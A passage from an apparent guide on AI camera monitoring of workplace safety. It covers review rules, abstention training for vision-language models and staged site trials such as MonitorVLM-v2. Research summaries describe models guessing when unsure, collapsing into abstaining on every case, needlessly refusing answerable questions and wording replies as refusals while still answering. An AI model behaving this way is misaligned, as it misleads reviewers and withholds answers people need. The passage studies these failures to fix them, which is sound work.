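- If a fact is missing, someone checks the records or asks the worker.

The site treats cases marked "cannot tell" as undecided, so they never count against the worker. A tired reviewer can choose "cannot tell" to avoid making a decision, so the site checks how often each reviewer uses it on old cases with clear answers.

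Each kind of decision has its own time limit and a default for when nobody answers:

| Decision | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm near a forklift or under the crane | None, because the alarm sounds before any review | Nothing goes on record |
| Hard-hat warning | 5 minutes | The system warns if the worker is still there and the probability is above 0.10, and otherwise logs the case as undecided |
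| Coaching talk | End of the next shift | No talk takes place |
| Entry on a personal file | 10 working days | The case closes with no finding |

If no reviewer answers, the system handles warnings as the cost table recommends for cases without a reviewer. It decides anything that could harm the worker's standing in the worker's favour. The log marks unanswered cases separately, because a growing number of them means that the site has too few reviewers.

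The reviewer should not report to the line manager of the people in the clips, who has a reason to clear cases when work is behind schedule and to uphold them against a worker they dislike. The reviewer's pay should not depend on how many cases they uphold or how often they agree with the system. A firm too small to separate the roles could exchange cases with another site or train a worker safety representative to review them.

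Before anything goes on a personal file, a second person reviews the case without knowing the first person's answer. A reviewer who upholds 90% of real violations and 5% of false ones multiplies the odds of a violation by 18 each time they uphold a case. A case that starts at 50% reaches 95% after one reviewer upholds it and 99.7% after two. The site requires 98.5% for a file entry, so this case needs the second review. A case that starts at 10% reaches only 67% after one reviewer upholds it and 97% after two, so two reviews alone aren't enough to file it.

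A second review works only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, so the second reviewer has to use something the first didn't have, such as another camera or the worker's own account. If each of the 30 possible file entries has a 50% chance of being correct before review, the first reviewer upholds about 14, and the second needs roughly half an hour a shift to watch them, plus time to talk to the workers. If the two disagree, nothing goes on file. Even if both uphold a detection, that is not enough for discipline or dismissal.

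## Train the model to abstain on the right cases

A reviewer on the invented site can answer "cannot tell". Most models rarely do so unless asked, because their training rewarded answers but not admissions of doubt. Developers can change the rewards, but a model may then learn to abstain on every difficult case, or to sound doubtful while still guessing.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace models' habit of guessing to how tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random averages half a point per question, while one that always answers "I don't know" gets zero. Nine of the ten popular language-model tests they checked give no credit for "I don't know". SafeSceneReason creates the same incentive to guess about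 workplace scenes because it counts an ambiguous reply as wrong.

Vision-language models behave as this account predicts. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested 11 models on 300 questions about ordinary photographs, half of which could not be answered from the picture. The eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and the three closed models on 16.3%. When asked directly whether the picture could answer the question, the open models identified 78% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 95%, but they also wrongly rejected 23% and 32% of the answerable ones, respectively.

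Telling a model to abstain when it is unsure is cheap, so a site should try that before paying for training. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence in a video was insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstentions on unanswerable cases rose from 30% to 83%, while its needless abstentions rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. But the effect depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as where the instruction appears. When Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) moved a similar instruction from before the question to after it in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, refusals fell by about 8 percentage points in two models and rose by 15 in another.

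### The penalty that makes abstaining pay

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from answering, which is more than 0 only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the model should answer above 0.50, with $\lambda = 3$ above 0.75, and with $\lambda = 9$ above 0.90. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their own formula gives 3.)

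A workplace needs different penalties for false alarms ($\lambda_F$) and misses ($\lambda_M$). If $p$ is now the probability of a violation, flagging has a higher expected score than abstaining when $p > \lambda_F/(1+\lambda_F)$, and passing does when $p < 1/(1+\lambda_M)$. Between those thresholds, the system should abstain or defer.

The invented site can derive the penalties from its costs. Compared with sending a case to a perfect reviewer, a right answer saves the 3-unit cost of review, a false alarm is 7 units worse and a miss is 87 units worse. Dividing by 3 gives a reward of 1 and penalties of 2.33 and 29. The thresholds are then 0.70 for flagging and 0.033 for passing, the same as in the site's cost calculation. A single penalty of 9 for both errors would let the system pass any case below 0.10, three times the limit set by the site's costs.

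### A threshold, a reject option or a reward

A site can set thresholds on the model's scores without retraining the model, but this works only if the scores reflect the model's uncertainty. He and Chen tested several signals on a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. One signal, how much repeated answers differed in meaning, separated answerable from unanswerable questions 69% of the time. A small classifier that used the model's scores for the first word of its reply did so 81% of the time, so the model's output held information about its uncertainty that the answers didn't show.

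A model with a reject option is trained to decide whether to answer. In 2019 Geifman and El-Yaniv described SelectiveNet, an image classifier with a second output that makes this decision. Training minimises the error rate on the answered cases and adds a penalty whenever the model answers less than a target share of cases, such as 97%. He and Chen trained vision-language models to do something similar, first writing a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" and then their reasoning and reply. The share of cases in which the model rightly answered or abstained rose from 57% to 86% for the 3B model, and from 59% to 89% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the larger model, however, the small classifier judged answerability correctly 87.3% of the time and the new token 88.3%, so most of the gain was available without retraining.

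The remaining route is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On factual questions with search results attached, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. They also varied the reward $r$ for abstaining, which should move the threshold to $(1+r)/2$:

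| Reward for abstaining | Threshold in theory | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 cut right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the answers the model gave up were therefore right, as expected for cases with confidence between 0.50 and 0.75. Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward of 0, but they score models by right answers minus wrong ones, which treats $\lambda$ as 1. If a wrong answer is three times as bad as a right one is good, the 0.5 reward gives the best result.

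Other rewards can work too. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a full point both for a right answer and for admitting uncertainty. A model could earn full points by never answering, but training also discourages large changes in behaviour, so the model kept its confident answers. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one test and from 49.4% to 60.9% on another.

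Training the model to decide when to abstain is too rigid for the invented site. A model that gives one verdict can't both warn a worker and send the same case for review, and it would need retraining whenever the site's costs changed. It is better to train the model to give an informative score and keep the thresholds outside the model.

### Labels for borderline clips

Developers often settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. Suppose five people label a clip filmed at dusk, and three see a bare head while two see a hat. A majority vote trains the model towards a score of 1, a certainty that the labellers didn't have. If the developers keep the split, the usual training loss is

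$$-0.6\ln s - 0.4\ln(1-s)$$

which is smallest at $s = 0.6$. Five labels for every clip are expensive, so a site could collect two and ask for three more when they differ. That slightly overstates certainty on clips where two people happened to agree.

Disagreement doesn't reveal every unclear case. Five people may all call a technician inside a barrier a violation because none of them can see the permit. The site also needs a "cannot tell" label with a reason, which its reviewers already record. The model can learn to recognise a blocked view. If the rule is unclear, someone should relabel the old clips once the safety committee has settled it. If the missing fact is a permit, the model should learn to send every such scene to the permit log.

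Written reasons also let people check why a model abstains. He and Chen attach a written rationale to every question in their data, and label each unanswerable question with at least one of six kinds of missing evidence. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) describes training a model to answer "None" when the object someone describes isn't in the picture. An early training stage discourages the model from refusing when the object is there, and a later stage rewards it for explaining the mismatch between the description and the picture.

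Models can learn shortcuts instead. In an earlier test set, the developers made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. He and Chen found that a classifier could identify the unanswerable ones with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. If most of the invented site's "cannot tell" clips come from the yard camera at dusk, its model may learn to abstain on any clip of the yard.

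Paired scenes make that shortcut useless. The site can film the same worker in the same spot and light, once with the head in view and once with a pallet stack in front of it. A second pair, with the head clearly visible in both scenes but a hat in only one, teaches the model to answer when it can. Pramono and colleagues built 1,404 such pairs from simulated physics, where the unanswerable version has a wall hiding the outcome, a video that stops too early or a question that makes no sense. Across 16 models, abstention was typically about four times as common when the question was flawed as when the video lacked the evidence. Training only on badly worded questions would therefore do little for a camera system.

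The training set also needs footage from many sites, and the test set needs footage from sites the model has never seen. He and Chen's 3B model made the right choice between answering and abstaining 86% of the time on questions like its training data, but only 57% and 55% on two other sets. Guessing would give about 50%. A vendor with footage from twelve sites could train on nine, tune settings on one and test on the other two. Splitting clips at random would put the same workers, cameras and light in both the training and test sets, which would hide the drop in accuracy. He and Chen used no workplace footage, so the drop at a new building site could be smaller or larger.

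### Abstaining on everything hard

Suppose half the training clips are clear and half are dark, and the model gets 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the dark ones right. With $\lambda = 9$, answering gives an average reward of $0.95 - 9 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ on clear clips and $0.60 - 9 \times 0.40 = -3$ on dark ones. The model should answer the clear clips and abstain on the dark ones. But if one internal signal controls abstention for both, the larger losses on dark clips can push the model towards abstaining on every clip, including the clear ones.

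*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the model may then get stuck. The pull of the reward is proportional to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the probability of answering. So is the pull of the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, which is meant to prevent such a collapse. This factor falls from 0.25 at $a = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $a = 0.01$, so both pulls become about 25 times weaker just when the model needs to recover. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart.

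The researchers tested this on a small language model, using a mixture of easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right. When the researchers removed only the rewards on the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. The probability also collapsed in a larger model and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

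They train the model to answer every question and report its confidence. Training rewards right answers and also scores the reported confidence with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The thresholds apply only when the system is in use. The reward for right answers must outweigh the Brier score, because otherwise a model can gain by getting hard questions reliably wrong and reporting low confidence. This method raised the small model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the same two rewards.

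Wei and colleagues saw no collapse with a penalty of 1, and Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn a positive reward on average. But *KARL* (2026) reports a collapse with the same rewards, so a low penalty doesn't always prevent one. Models also react very differently to the same reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), one small model went from almost never abstaining on medical questions to always abstaining as the reward for "I don't know" rose from −0.5 to 0.3. At 0.3, another model abstained on 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

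Fixed labels can also make a model abstain too often on unfamiliar material. As a comparison with training by rewards, Wei and colleagues found the questions that a model failed in all 256 attempts, relabelled them "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on the result. On a set of school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right. The original model got 83.0% right, and the model trained with rewards abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. On a worksite, the over-cautious model would send a reviewer nearly every clip from a new camera.

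### Doubtful words and hidden answers

A model can also learn to express doubt while still trying to answer. Suresh and colleagues trained three vision-language models with four methods and tested them on 900 questions that the pictures couldn't answer. Two of the methods raised the refusal rate to 84–95%, even without an instruction to refuse. But in the worst case, a third of the replies used the language of refusal and still attempted an answer.

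On the invented site, such a reply might be: "The head is not clearly visible, but the worker appears to have no hat." Software that searches for "not clearly visible" would log an abstention, while a supervisor who reads the text would see an accusation. The model should therefore give its verdict in a separate field, and the site should check that the text agrees with it. He and Chen did this with their answer-or-abstain token. In one version of their training, the text contradicted the token in 11% of replies. After they added a penalty for text that would fit the opposite token equally well, the rate fell below 1%.

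A model can correctly abstain but give the wrong reason. When He and Chen had the small classifier make the decision and the untrained 3B model write the reply, 81% of the decisions were right, but only 26% of the replies contained a right answer or a valid reason for abstaining. A reviewer who is told that the head was hidden may ask for a camera to be moved when the problem was poor light.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and abstain when the picture shows the answer. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three vision-language models questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain, unsupported or not visible. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, never abstained without the instruction but abstained on 32%, 28% and 56% of the questions in three test sets with it.

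Gupta and Chakraborty corrupted the picture and measured how much the score for the first word of the reply changed, to test whether the picture still affected the models. The score changed for abstentions as well as answers, and they conclude that the models could still see the answer. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because an unclear picture can also cause a model to abstain.

In their next experiment, they identified the direction in Qwen3-VL's internal activations that separates abstentions from answers, and shifted the activations away from it. On one set of everyday questions, abstentions fell from 32% to 9%, while right answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%, so most of the abstentions that the shift removed had been needless. On a set that asks whether an object is present, abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, while right answers rose from 41% to 68% and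 wrong ones from 3% to 33%, so about half of the abstentions removed there had prevented a mistake.

An instruction caused these abstentions, so the study doesn't show how often training causes similar ones. A site can still use the idea without touching the model's activations, by asking for a forced answer on every clip where the model abstained and comparing those answers with what people see. The model is abstaining too much if 95% of the forced answers are right, but it was right to abstain if only about half are right on a yes-or-no question.

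### A proposed test: degrade the clip, then restore it

This test is a proposal for worksites, though researchers have tried parts of it on other images. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) comes closest. It adds noise or blur to medical images in steps until they are black, and counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each step. It then repeats the run without the option to abstain.

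The site would start with 100 clear hard-hat clips, half of them showing violations. Engineers would make several versions of each clip, with a pallet stack covering progressively more of the worker's head, and separate sets with increasing darkness and increasing blur. Five people and the model would each judge every version. The human judgments are needed because the model should abstain based on how much evidence is lost, which can differ from the amount of damage. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), the human reference for abstention stays near zero when one or two of three kinds of input are corrupted, because the clean input is enough, and jumps to nearly 100% when all three are corrupted.

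A control version blurs only the background. If abstentions rise there, the model is reacting to poor image quality in general and not to a hidden head. Invented results for three models might look like this:

| Version of the clip | People who can tell | Sound model abstains | Over-cautious model abstains | Overconfident model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| Background blurred | 100% | 3% | 80% | 0% |
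| Head half covered | 50% | 55% | 98% | 3% |
| Head fully covered | 0% | 97% | 100% | 5% |
| Clear again | 100% | 3% | 62% | 0% |

Pramono and colleagues' score multiplies the share of clear clips that a model gets right by the difference between its abstention rates on unanswerable and clear clips (unanswerable minus clear). If the three models get 96%, 40% and 97% of the clear clips right, they score 0.91, 0.16 and 0.05. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0. The best score among the 16 models in *TRAPSBench* was 0.29 without an instruction about abstaining and 0.57 with one.

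Existing results suggest that many models would fail. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models kept 29% to 48% of their answers at every level of blur, including one at which the outlines of objects had disappeared. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) covers the part of the picture that a question depends on, step by step. The model's average confidence fell, but its confidence moved the wrong way in 307 of 704 steps. A smooth average can hide erratic behaviour on single clips, so the site should also count the clips that go from "abstain" back to an answer as the head disappears.

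Showing the original clip again proves little, because most systems give the same verdict on the same input. The engineers should instead use continuous video in which a pallet stack moves in front of the worker and then away. A system that adds up evidence from frame to frame should answer, abstain, and answer again within a second or two. If it stays undecided after the worker's head reappears, old frames or a quiet period may be delaying the answer.

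Developers can train for this behaviour. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pairing clean and corrupted versions of an image and penalising the model unless its confidence falls on the corrupted one, and falls further when the corruption is worse. But a model trained on artificial blur may learn only to recognise artificial blur, so the test should use kinds of damage left out of training. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), which degrades images until a model first fails to recognise them, warns that such damage doesn't represent hidden objects, odd angles or low light. The site should therefore add real clips of dust, glare and dusk from its own cameras to the test. The test would still cover only doubt that comes from the picture, not doubt about a permit.

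## Test the system on site and learn from past deployments

A model that abstains sensibly on blurred test clips can still fail on site. A camera may hang too high, the supervisor may be too busy to answer, or the vendor's settings may suit another kind of building. The employer has to find these problems in a trial before anyone's safety or job depends on the system, and has to put the trial's measures and stopping rules in writing before it starts.

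### A trial in three stages

The invented site first consults the people it will monitor. Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) interviewed transport companies about cameras that detect tired or distracted drivers. All the companies stressed consulting drivers first, and some said they would have succeeded sooner if they had consulted them more. The resulting guide, *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology (FDDT)* (2024), also recommends a pilot with a small group before a wider launch. At the invented site, the safety committee, which includes workers, must approve the trial plan.

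In the first stage, the cameras and the model run for ten shifts as they would in normal use, but nobody receives an alert and nothing goes on a worker's file. Engineers look for dead cameras and check each camera's count of people against the gate sign-ins. Meanwhile, two observers who can't see the system's output walk the site at random times and note who is bareheaded. Their count gives the site a baseline that doesn't depend on the system. The observers should start before the cameras go up, because workers may behave differently once they know about the cameras.

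Running the system silently raises an ethical problem, since it may detect someone in danger and warn nobody. The NHVR guide says companies have a responsibility to act on the information they have. The invented site therefore has no silent stage for the crane and the forklifts. Their existing barriers stay in place, and the new alarms sound from the first day.

In the second stage, which lasts 20 shifts, the alerts stay off while reviewers judge every detection, including those that the context rules and the second automated check would remove. This takes about eight hours of work per shift, so the site has to bring in extra reviewers. After filtering, the supervisor would get about 30 alerts a shift, or 600 over the stage. If 40% of those are real, the trial will measure that share to within about 4 percentage points.

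The committee has to define a false alarm before counting any. The NHVR guide gives the example of a driver who looks away from the windscreen while reversing and sets off a distraction alert. The driver calls it a false alarm, while the vendor says the device worked as designed. The hypothetical site would count it as false because the driver broke no rule. The site also keeps the settings fixed during each stage, because a camera set to report eyes closed for 1.5 seconds will flag more drivers as tired than one set to 2.5 seconds, even if the drivers are the same.

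In the third stage, live alerts start in the loading bay and expand to one more area every four weeks, while the system stays silent in the rest. If violations fall only where alerts are live, the alerts are probably the cause, but if violations fall everywhere at once, the cause may be the weather, a new foreman or talk about the cameras.

| What the site measures | Move to the next stage if | Stop or go back a stage if |
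|---|---|---|
| Working cameras | Each camera works for at least 95% of the shift | A camera at the crane or forklifts fails and nobody notices |
| Share of alerts that are real | At least 30% over 20 shifts | Fewer than 10 in a block of 50 are real |
| Alerts per supervisor per shift | 48 or fewer | More than 48 for three shifts running |
| Supervisor's response | At least 80% answered within five minutes | Less than 60% in any week |
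| Effect on workers | No rejected or undecided case reaches a personal file | One does |

If 40% of alerts are real, fewer than one in a thousand blocks of 50 alerts will contain under 10 real ones, so chance alone will rarely stop the trial. The rules have to be set before the trial because a manager who has already paid for the system will be tempted to extend a bad trial by a month or find a measure that improved.

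### MonitorVLM-v2: a test with few harmless clips

*MonitorVLM-v2*, published in August 2026, describes a trial that also began with tests on recorded clips and ended in a working underground mine. A small detector checks for people once a second. When it finds someone, a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters processes three frames from a three-second window and outputs a single symbol, which stands for one of 35 safety rules or for "no violation". This takes 0.15 to 0.39 seconds, compared with 3.8 to 6.4 seconds when the model writes out its reasoning. The short answers are 4.66 percentage points less accurate on average, which seems acceptable for a warning that has to arrive in time.

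A worker the first detector misses never reaches the model. That detector is from the same YOLO11 family as the one that missed most people at night in the driving tests by Mahin and colleagues. It may do better in an underground mine, which has its own lighting, but a site should measure the detector's performance separately.

The developers trained the model on 13,079 labelled events, 61% of them violations. It first learned to copy the correct answers. Reinforcement learning then gave it 1 point for the right rule and −1 for anything else, with no reward for abstaining. This penalized false alarms and misses equally.

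On 862 test clips, the model was right 69.84% of the time. It had to name the exact rule to be marked right, so some of its 185 "misses" may have been violations it detected but reported under the wrong rule. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 56.73% without any training on the mine's footage. All three general-purpose models now have successors.

The test included only 130 clips without a violation, and the model wrongly flagged 75 of them, or 58%. The reported precision was still 87.94% because 85% of the test clips showed violations. A system that flagged all 862 clips and always named the right rule would have a precision of 85%.

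Reinforcement learning seems to have increased false alarms. The published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged between 30 and 37 of the 130 clips before that step, and about 43 after training with GRPO, a standard alternative. Recall rose from 58% to 75%. The developers defend this trade-off by arguing that a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm, which is reasonable up to a point. At the invented site, with 10,000 checks a shift, the same error rates would produce about 5,740 false alarms and 37 correct flags, a precision of 0.6%. The mine's 130 clips may have been unusually confusing, in which case ordinary footage would produce far fewer false alarms.

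*MonitorVLM* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from the same group, did better on harmless clips. It used a much larger model and wrongly flagged 95 of 633 compliant clips, or 15%, in a test on 2,055 recorded clips and 40 rules from one mine. It took about 17.6 seconds to answer on eight high-end processors, so it could only review recorded video. At the invented site, a 15% rate would still cause about 1,500 false alarms a shift.

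Wu and colleagues also sorted the earlier system's 243 errors by cause. Poor or harsh light accounted for 43%, camera distance or angle for 25%, blocked views for 23% and overlapping workers for 9%. A site could address the first two with lamps and better camera positions during silent running, before paying for more training. Software that enlarged and sharpened distant workers raised recall by about 7 points, but the researchers warn that it can invent details of small objects such as helmets. Sites using it should keep the original frames so that reviewers don't treat invented details as evidence.

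A model drafted each of their training labels, and experts had to correct 31% of the drafts. A site that let the vendor's model label the trial clips would be partly testing the model against its own output.

### MonitorVLM-v2: sending doubtful clips to experts

The newer system uses entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities, to decide how to present each clip for review. If entropy is low, a person sees the model's top answer and confirms or rejects it. If entropy is high, an expert sees the three most likely answers and chooses one. The system records a violation only after a person has confirmed it.

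The developers set the entropy threshold at 0.001. A model that puts 99.99% of its probability on one answer and the rest on another has an entropy of about 0.001, so a clip counts as doubtful if the model is even slightly less certain than that. Probabilities that extreme are unlikely to be calibrated, and one possible reason is the training reward. If the evidence makes rule A 60% likely and rule B 40% likely, a model that always answers A earns 0.2 points on average, while one that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.04. The reward therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty about A, even though the evidence makes A only 60% likely.

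Wrong answers still had higher entropy than right ones, and the gap was clearest after the reinforcement learning. The published result on how well entropy separates the two is hard to interpret.

The developers report that the low-entropy path correctly resolved 602 clips and the expert path recovered another 247, leaving only 13 errors in 862. But 602 is also the total number of clips the model got right without any triage (547 violations and 55 harmless clips). The claim can be correct as written only if all of those clips had entropy below the threshold. More likely, the 602 includes some that would also have gone to the experts. The developers don't report how many clips the experts would have to examine, so readers can't calculate the experts' workload.

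For the 247 recovered clips, the right answer was among the model's top three. Counting them as resolved assumes that an expert would always pick it, but no expert made these choices in the test. If experts picked correctly nine times in ten, they would recover 222 clips, and the total would fall from 98.5% to 95.6%, which would still be a good result. The low-entropy path also needs a test with people, since a reviewer who sees one high-confidence answer may simply accept it, as the students steering simulated ships often did.

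### MonitorVLM-v2: four months underground

Before the live trial, inspectors corrected the labels on clips where the model was doubtful or wrong, and the developers added 500 of these to the training data in each of four rounds. Accuracy rose from 69.84% to 77.21%, while a copy of the model trained without the new clips stayed near 69.90%. That is a large gain from adding 2,000 clips to the original 13,079. The new clips came from the mine where the system would work, so the gain shows that the model can adapt to a site, but not that it would do better at another mine. The developers also don't say whether false alarms fell, which can't be inferred from overall accuracy.

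The adapted model then watched ten cameras around the clock for four months. People confirmed 89 violations that it found. The mine's two inspectors, watching the same cameras for 18 hours a day, found 32. The two lists overlapped:

| Who found the violation | Number |
|---|---|
| Only the system | 64 |
| Both | 25 |
| Only the inspectors | 7 |
| Total confirmed | 96 |

The system found 2.78 times as many violations as the inspectors, but it also watched for six more hours a day. If violations were spread evenly over 24 hours, the system would have found about 67 during the inspectors' hours, or 2.1 times as many as they did. The developers don't give the times of the 64 violations that only the system found. If all of them fell in the six hours without inspectors, which is unlikely, the system would have found 25 violations during the inspectors' hours and the inspectors 32. A table of violations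 by hour would show how the two compared while both were watching.

Still, the result is encouraging, because the system probably found violations that tired people watching ten screens had overlooked, and it gave the mine some monitoring at night. It found all 18 cases of phone use and all 12 missing helmets on the confirmed list. But with only 12 missing helmets, the true detection rate for them could plausibly be as low as 78%. The list also excludes any violations that both the system and the inspectors missed, and a site can estimate how many there were only by sampling the remaining footage.

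The developers leave out the most important figures, the total number of alerts and the number that inspectors rejected. They do list seven incorrect identifications in four categories, such as driving with a door open and climbing low railings. If those were the only false alarms, 89 of 96 reports were right, a precision of 93%. That would be surprisingly high for a model that had flagged more than half of the harmless clips in its test, even after the extra training. The seven errors may instead be violations that the system assigned to the wrong rule. The number of violations that only the inspectors caught was also seven, though that could be a coincidence.

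A rough calculation shows how much the missing total matters. Ten cameras produce 288,000 three-second windows a day. If a worker is visible in 1% of them, the model would judge about 346,000 clips over 120 days. If it wrongly flagged 1% of these, inspectors would have rejected about 3,500 alerts, or 39 for every confirmed violation. Seven false alarms would mean an error rate of 0.002%. Both outcomes are consistent with the 89 confirmed violations, but a supervisor could tolerate only the system with seven false alarms.

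Another limitation is that the trial counted violations that people confirmed but did not measure whether workers then behaved more safely or whether fewer of them got hurt.

### Truck drivers and the people who check the alarms

An Australian freight company ran something close to a staged trial between 2011 and 2015, using a dashboard camera from Seeing Machines, which sells driver-monitoring systems. Throughout, a trained person at the vendor's centre checked each detection by watching a three-second video. In the first period, the camera recorded signs of fatigue but warned nobody. In the second, an alarm sounded and the seat vibrated when the camera detected a driver's eyes closing. In the third, the vendor's staff also told the company about each event they had verified, and the company could call the driver, suggest a break or send a replacement.

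During the silent period, there were 56 verified fatigue events per 1,000 hours of driving. After adjustment for hours driven, the rate was 66% lower with the alarms and 94% lower when the company also heard about each event. The data covered 342 trucks and nearly 80 million kilometres, but only 16 trucks took part in the silent period. Among those 16 trucks, the rates were 69% and 97% lower, so the changing mix of trucks doesn't explain the result.

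Other explanations remain because the periods followed one another with no comparison group, and the company had a strong safety programme that may have changed over the same years. The camera that triggered the alarms also supplied the results. It discards frames in which it can't track the eyelids, and some sunglasses block its infrared light, so a driver who disliked the alarm could have lowered the count by wearing them. Seeing Machines paid for the analysis and employed one of the researchers and the people who verified the events. Nobody measured crashes, near misses or drifting out of lane.

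The human check didn't make the alarms in the cab more accurate, because they sounded before anyone had reviewed them. The extra gain in the last period must have come from the company's involvement, whether from the calls, the breaks or the drivers' knowledge that someone would ring. A site's reviewers may therefore do more good by prompting helpful conversations than by improving the detector's precision.

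The NHVR guide gives an example of such a conversation. After a second fatigue alert in one shift, a driver told the supervisor that a teething baby was keeping the family awake. The supervisor told the driver to stop whenever necessary, and the company moved the driver's shifts to later start times. The driver would probably not have mentioned the baby if the company had treated the alerts as misconduct.

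False-alarm rates from working fleets are scarce. *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection* used 25,000 six-second alarm clips from 4,851 vehicles of a large logistics company, recorded between April and July 2022. It reports that the cameras had a high false-alarm rate because they couldn't reliably tell tired drivers from alert ones, but it gives no figure. Operators told NHVR researchers that false alerts were a problem but the safety benefits far outweighed it.

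The opinions of people who work with the alarms deserve some weight. Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer (2019), in *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, report that nearly all of the close to 80 people interviewed at 12 freight and bus companies believed the technology would greatly reduce fatigue and distraction. But the regulator, NHVR, had chosen the companies from volunteers that already used or supplied such systems, so firms that had tried the cameras and given up were unlikely to be among them. Higginson and colleagues also cite the project's first phase, a review of existing technology, which concluded that the field lacked substantive evidence. Similarly, in NHVR's *Fatigue detection paper probes technology* (2019), a fatigue specialist at the regulator said that independent information on effectiveness was limited.

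Monash University's *World-first study tests distraction and fatigue in drivers* describes a study with Seeing Machines, a haulage firm and Volvo that covered over 100 drivers, 22,000 trips and 1.5 million kilometres. Australian motoring clubs also paid for university research comparing several devices. The research's two recommendations were a sleepiness test before driving and cameras that detect closing eyelids (NRMA, 2025). Part of the research used a controlled track to measure how well devices predicted a driver's fatigue at the end of the drive. A track lets researchers keep people awake safely and compare devices under the same conditions, but it can't show how drivers respond to an alarm after months of hearing it.

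### Oil rigs, reversing vehicles and staff messages

Some of the most striking and least detailed claims are about site video. *AI Eyes on the Rig*, an article in the oil industry magazine JPT, reports that safety violations fell 80% at an offshore site near Abu Dhabi after the operator added AI to its cameras. The article doesn't give the number of violations, the length of the trial or any comparison site, and its main picture comes from viAct, a company that sells such systems.

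Tuning alone could produce a fall of that size. The article recommends spending several weeks adjusting the system to each site's light, camera angles and movement patterns. Suppose the invented site had counted all 244 flags a shift as violations. If tuning then removed 195 of the 199 false alarms, the count would fall by 80%, to 49, even though the same 45 violations continued. The improvement in the article may well be real, since the steepest fall came when supervisors used the data to find the zones and shifts with repeated incursions. Independent observers could have shown how much of the fall came from fewer violations.

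JPT also advises operators to begin with one high-risk task, such as lifting, and to send alerts through the channels supervisors already use. Both suggestions seem sensible and make a trial easier to run.

Reversing vehicles pose a different problem, because the events that matter are rare. Ruff (2006) tested a radar warning system on a dump truck at a surface mine and analysed the rear unit's alarms while the truck was reversing. This design would also be useful for forklifts, since it counts alarms only when the vehicle is moving towards the danger. The alarm rates wouldn't transfer, however, because a forklift in a warehouse passes within a metre of racks, pallets and people all day.

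The invented site can't wait for real near misses, so engineers test the forklift alarm after hours with a dummy on a trolley. They place the dummy behind the reversing truck in different positions, clothing and light. If the alarm catches it 59 times out of 59, the site can be 95% confident that the alarm misses fewer than one in 20 such cases. These tests measure misses, and normal daytime driving shows how often the alarm goes off falsely. A person may crouch or step out from behind a rack, so engineers should make the dummy do both.

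Software that reads messages or rosters needs a different kind of trial, since few of its detections concern injuries. The trial would compare the number of cases that investigators uphold with the number of people they investigate and clear. The Metropolitan Police statement gives no figure for people cleared. An employer could first run the software on closed cases with the names removed. Running it silently on live messages is harder to justify, because people lose some privacy when a reviewer sees their private messages, even if no alert follows.

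### How sellers use test results

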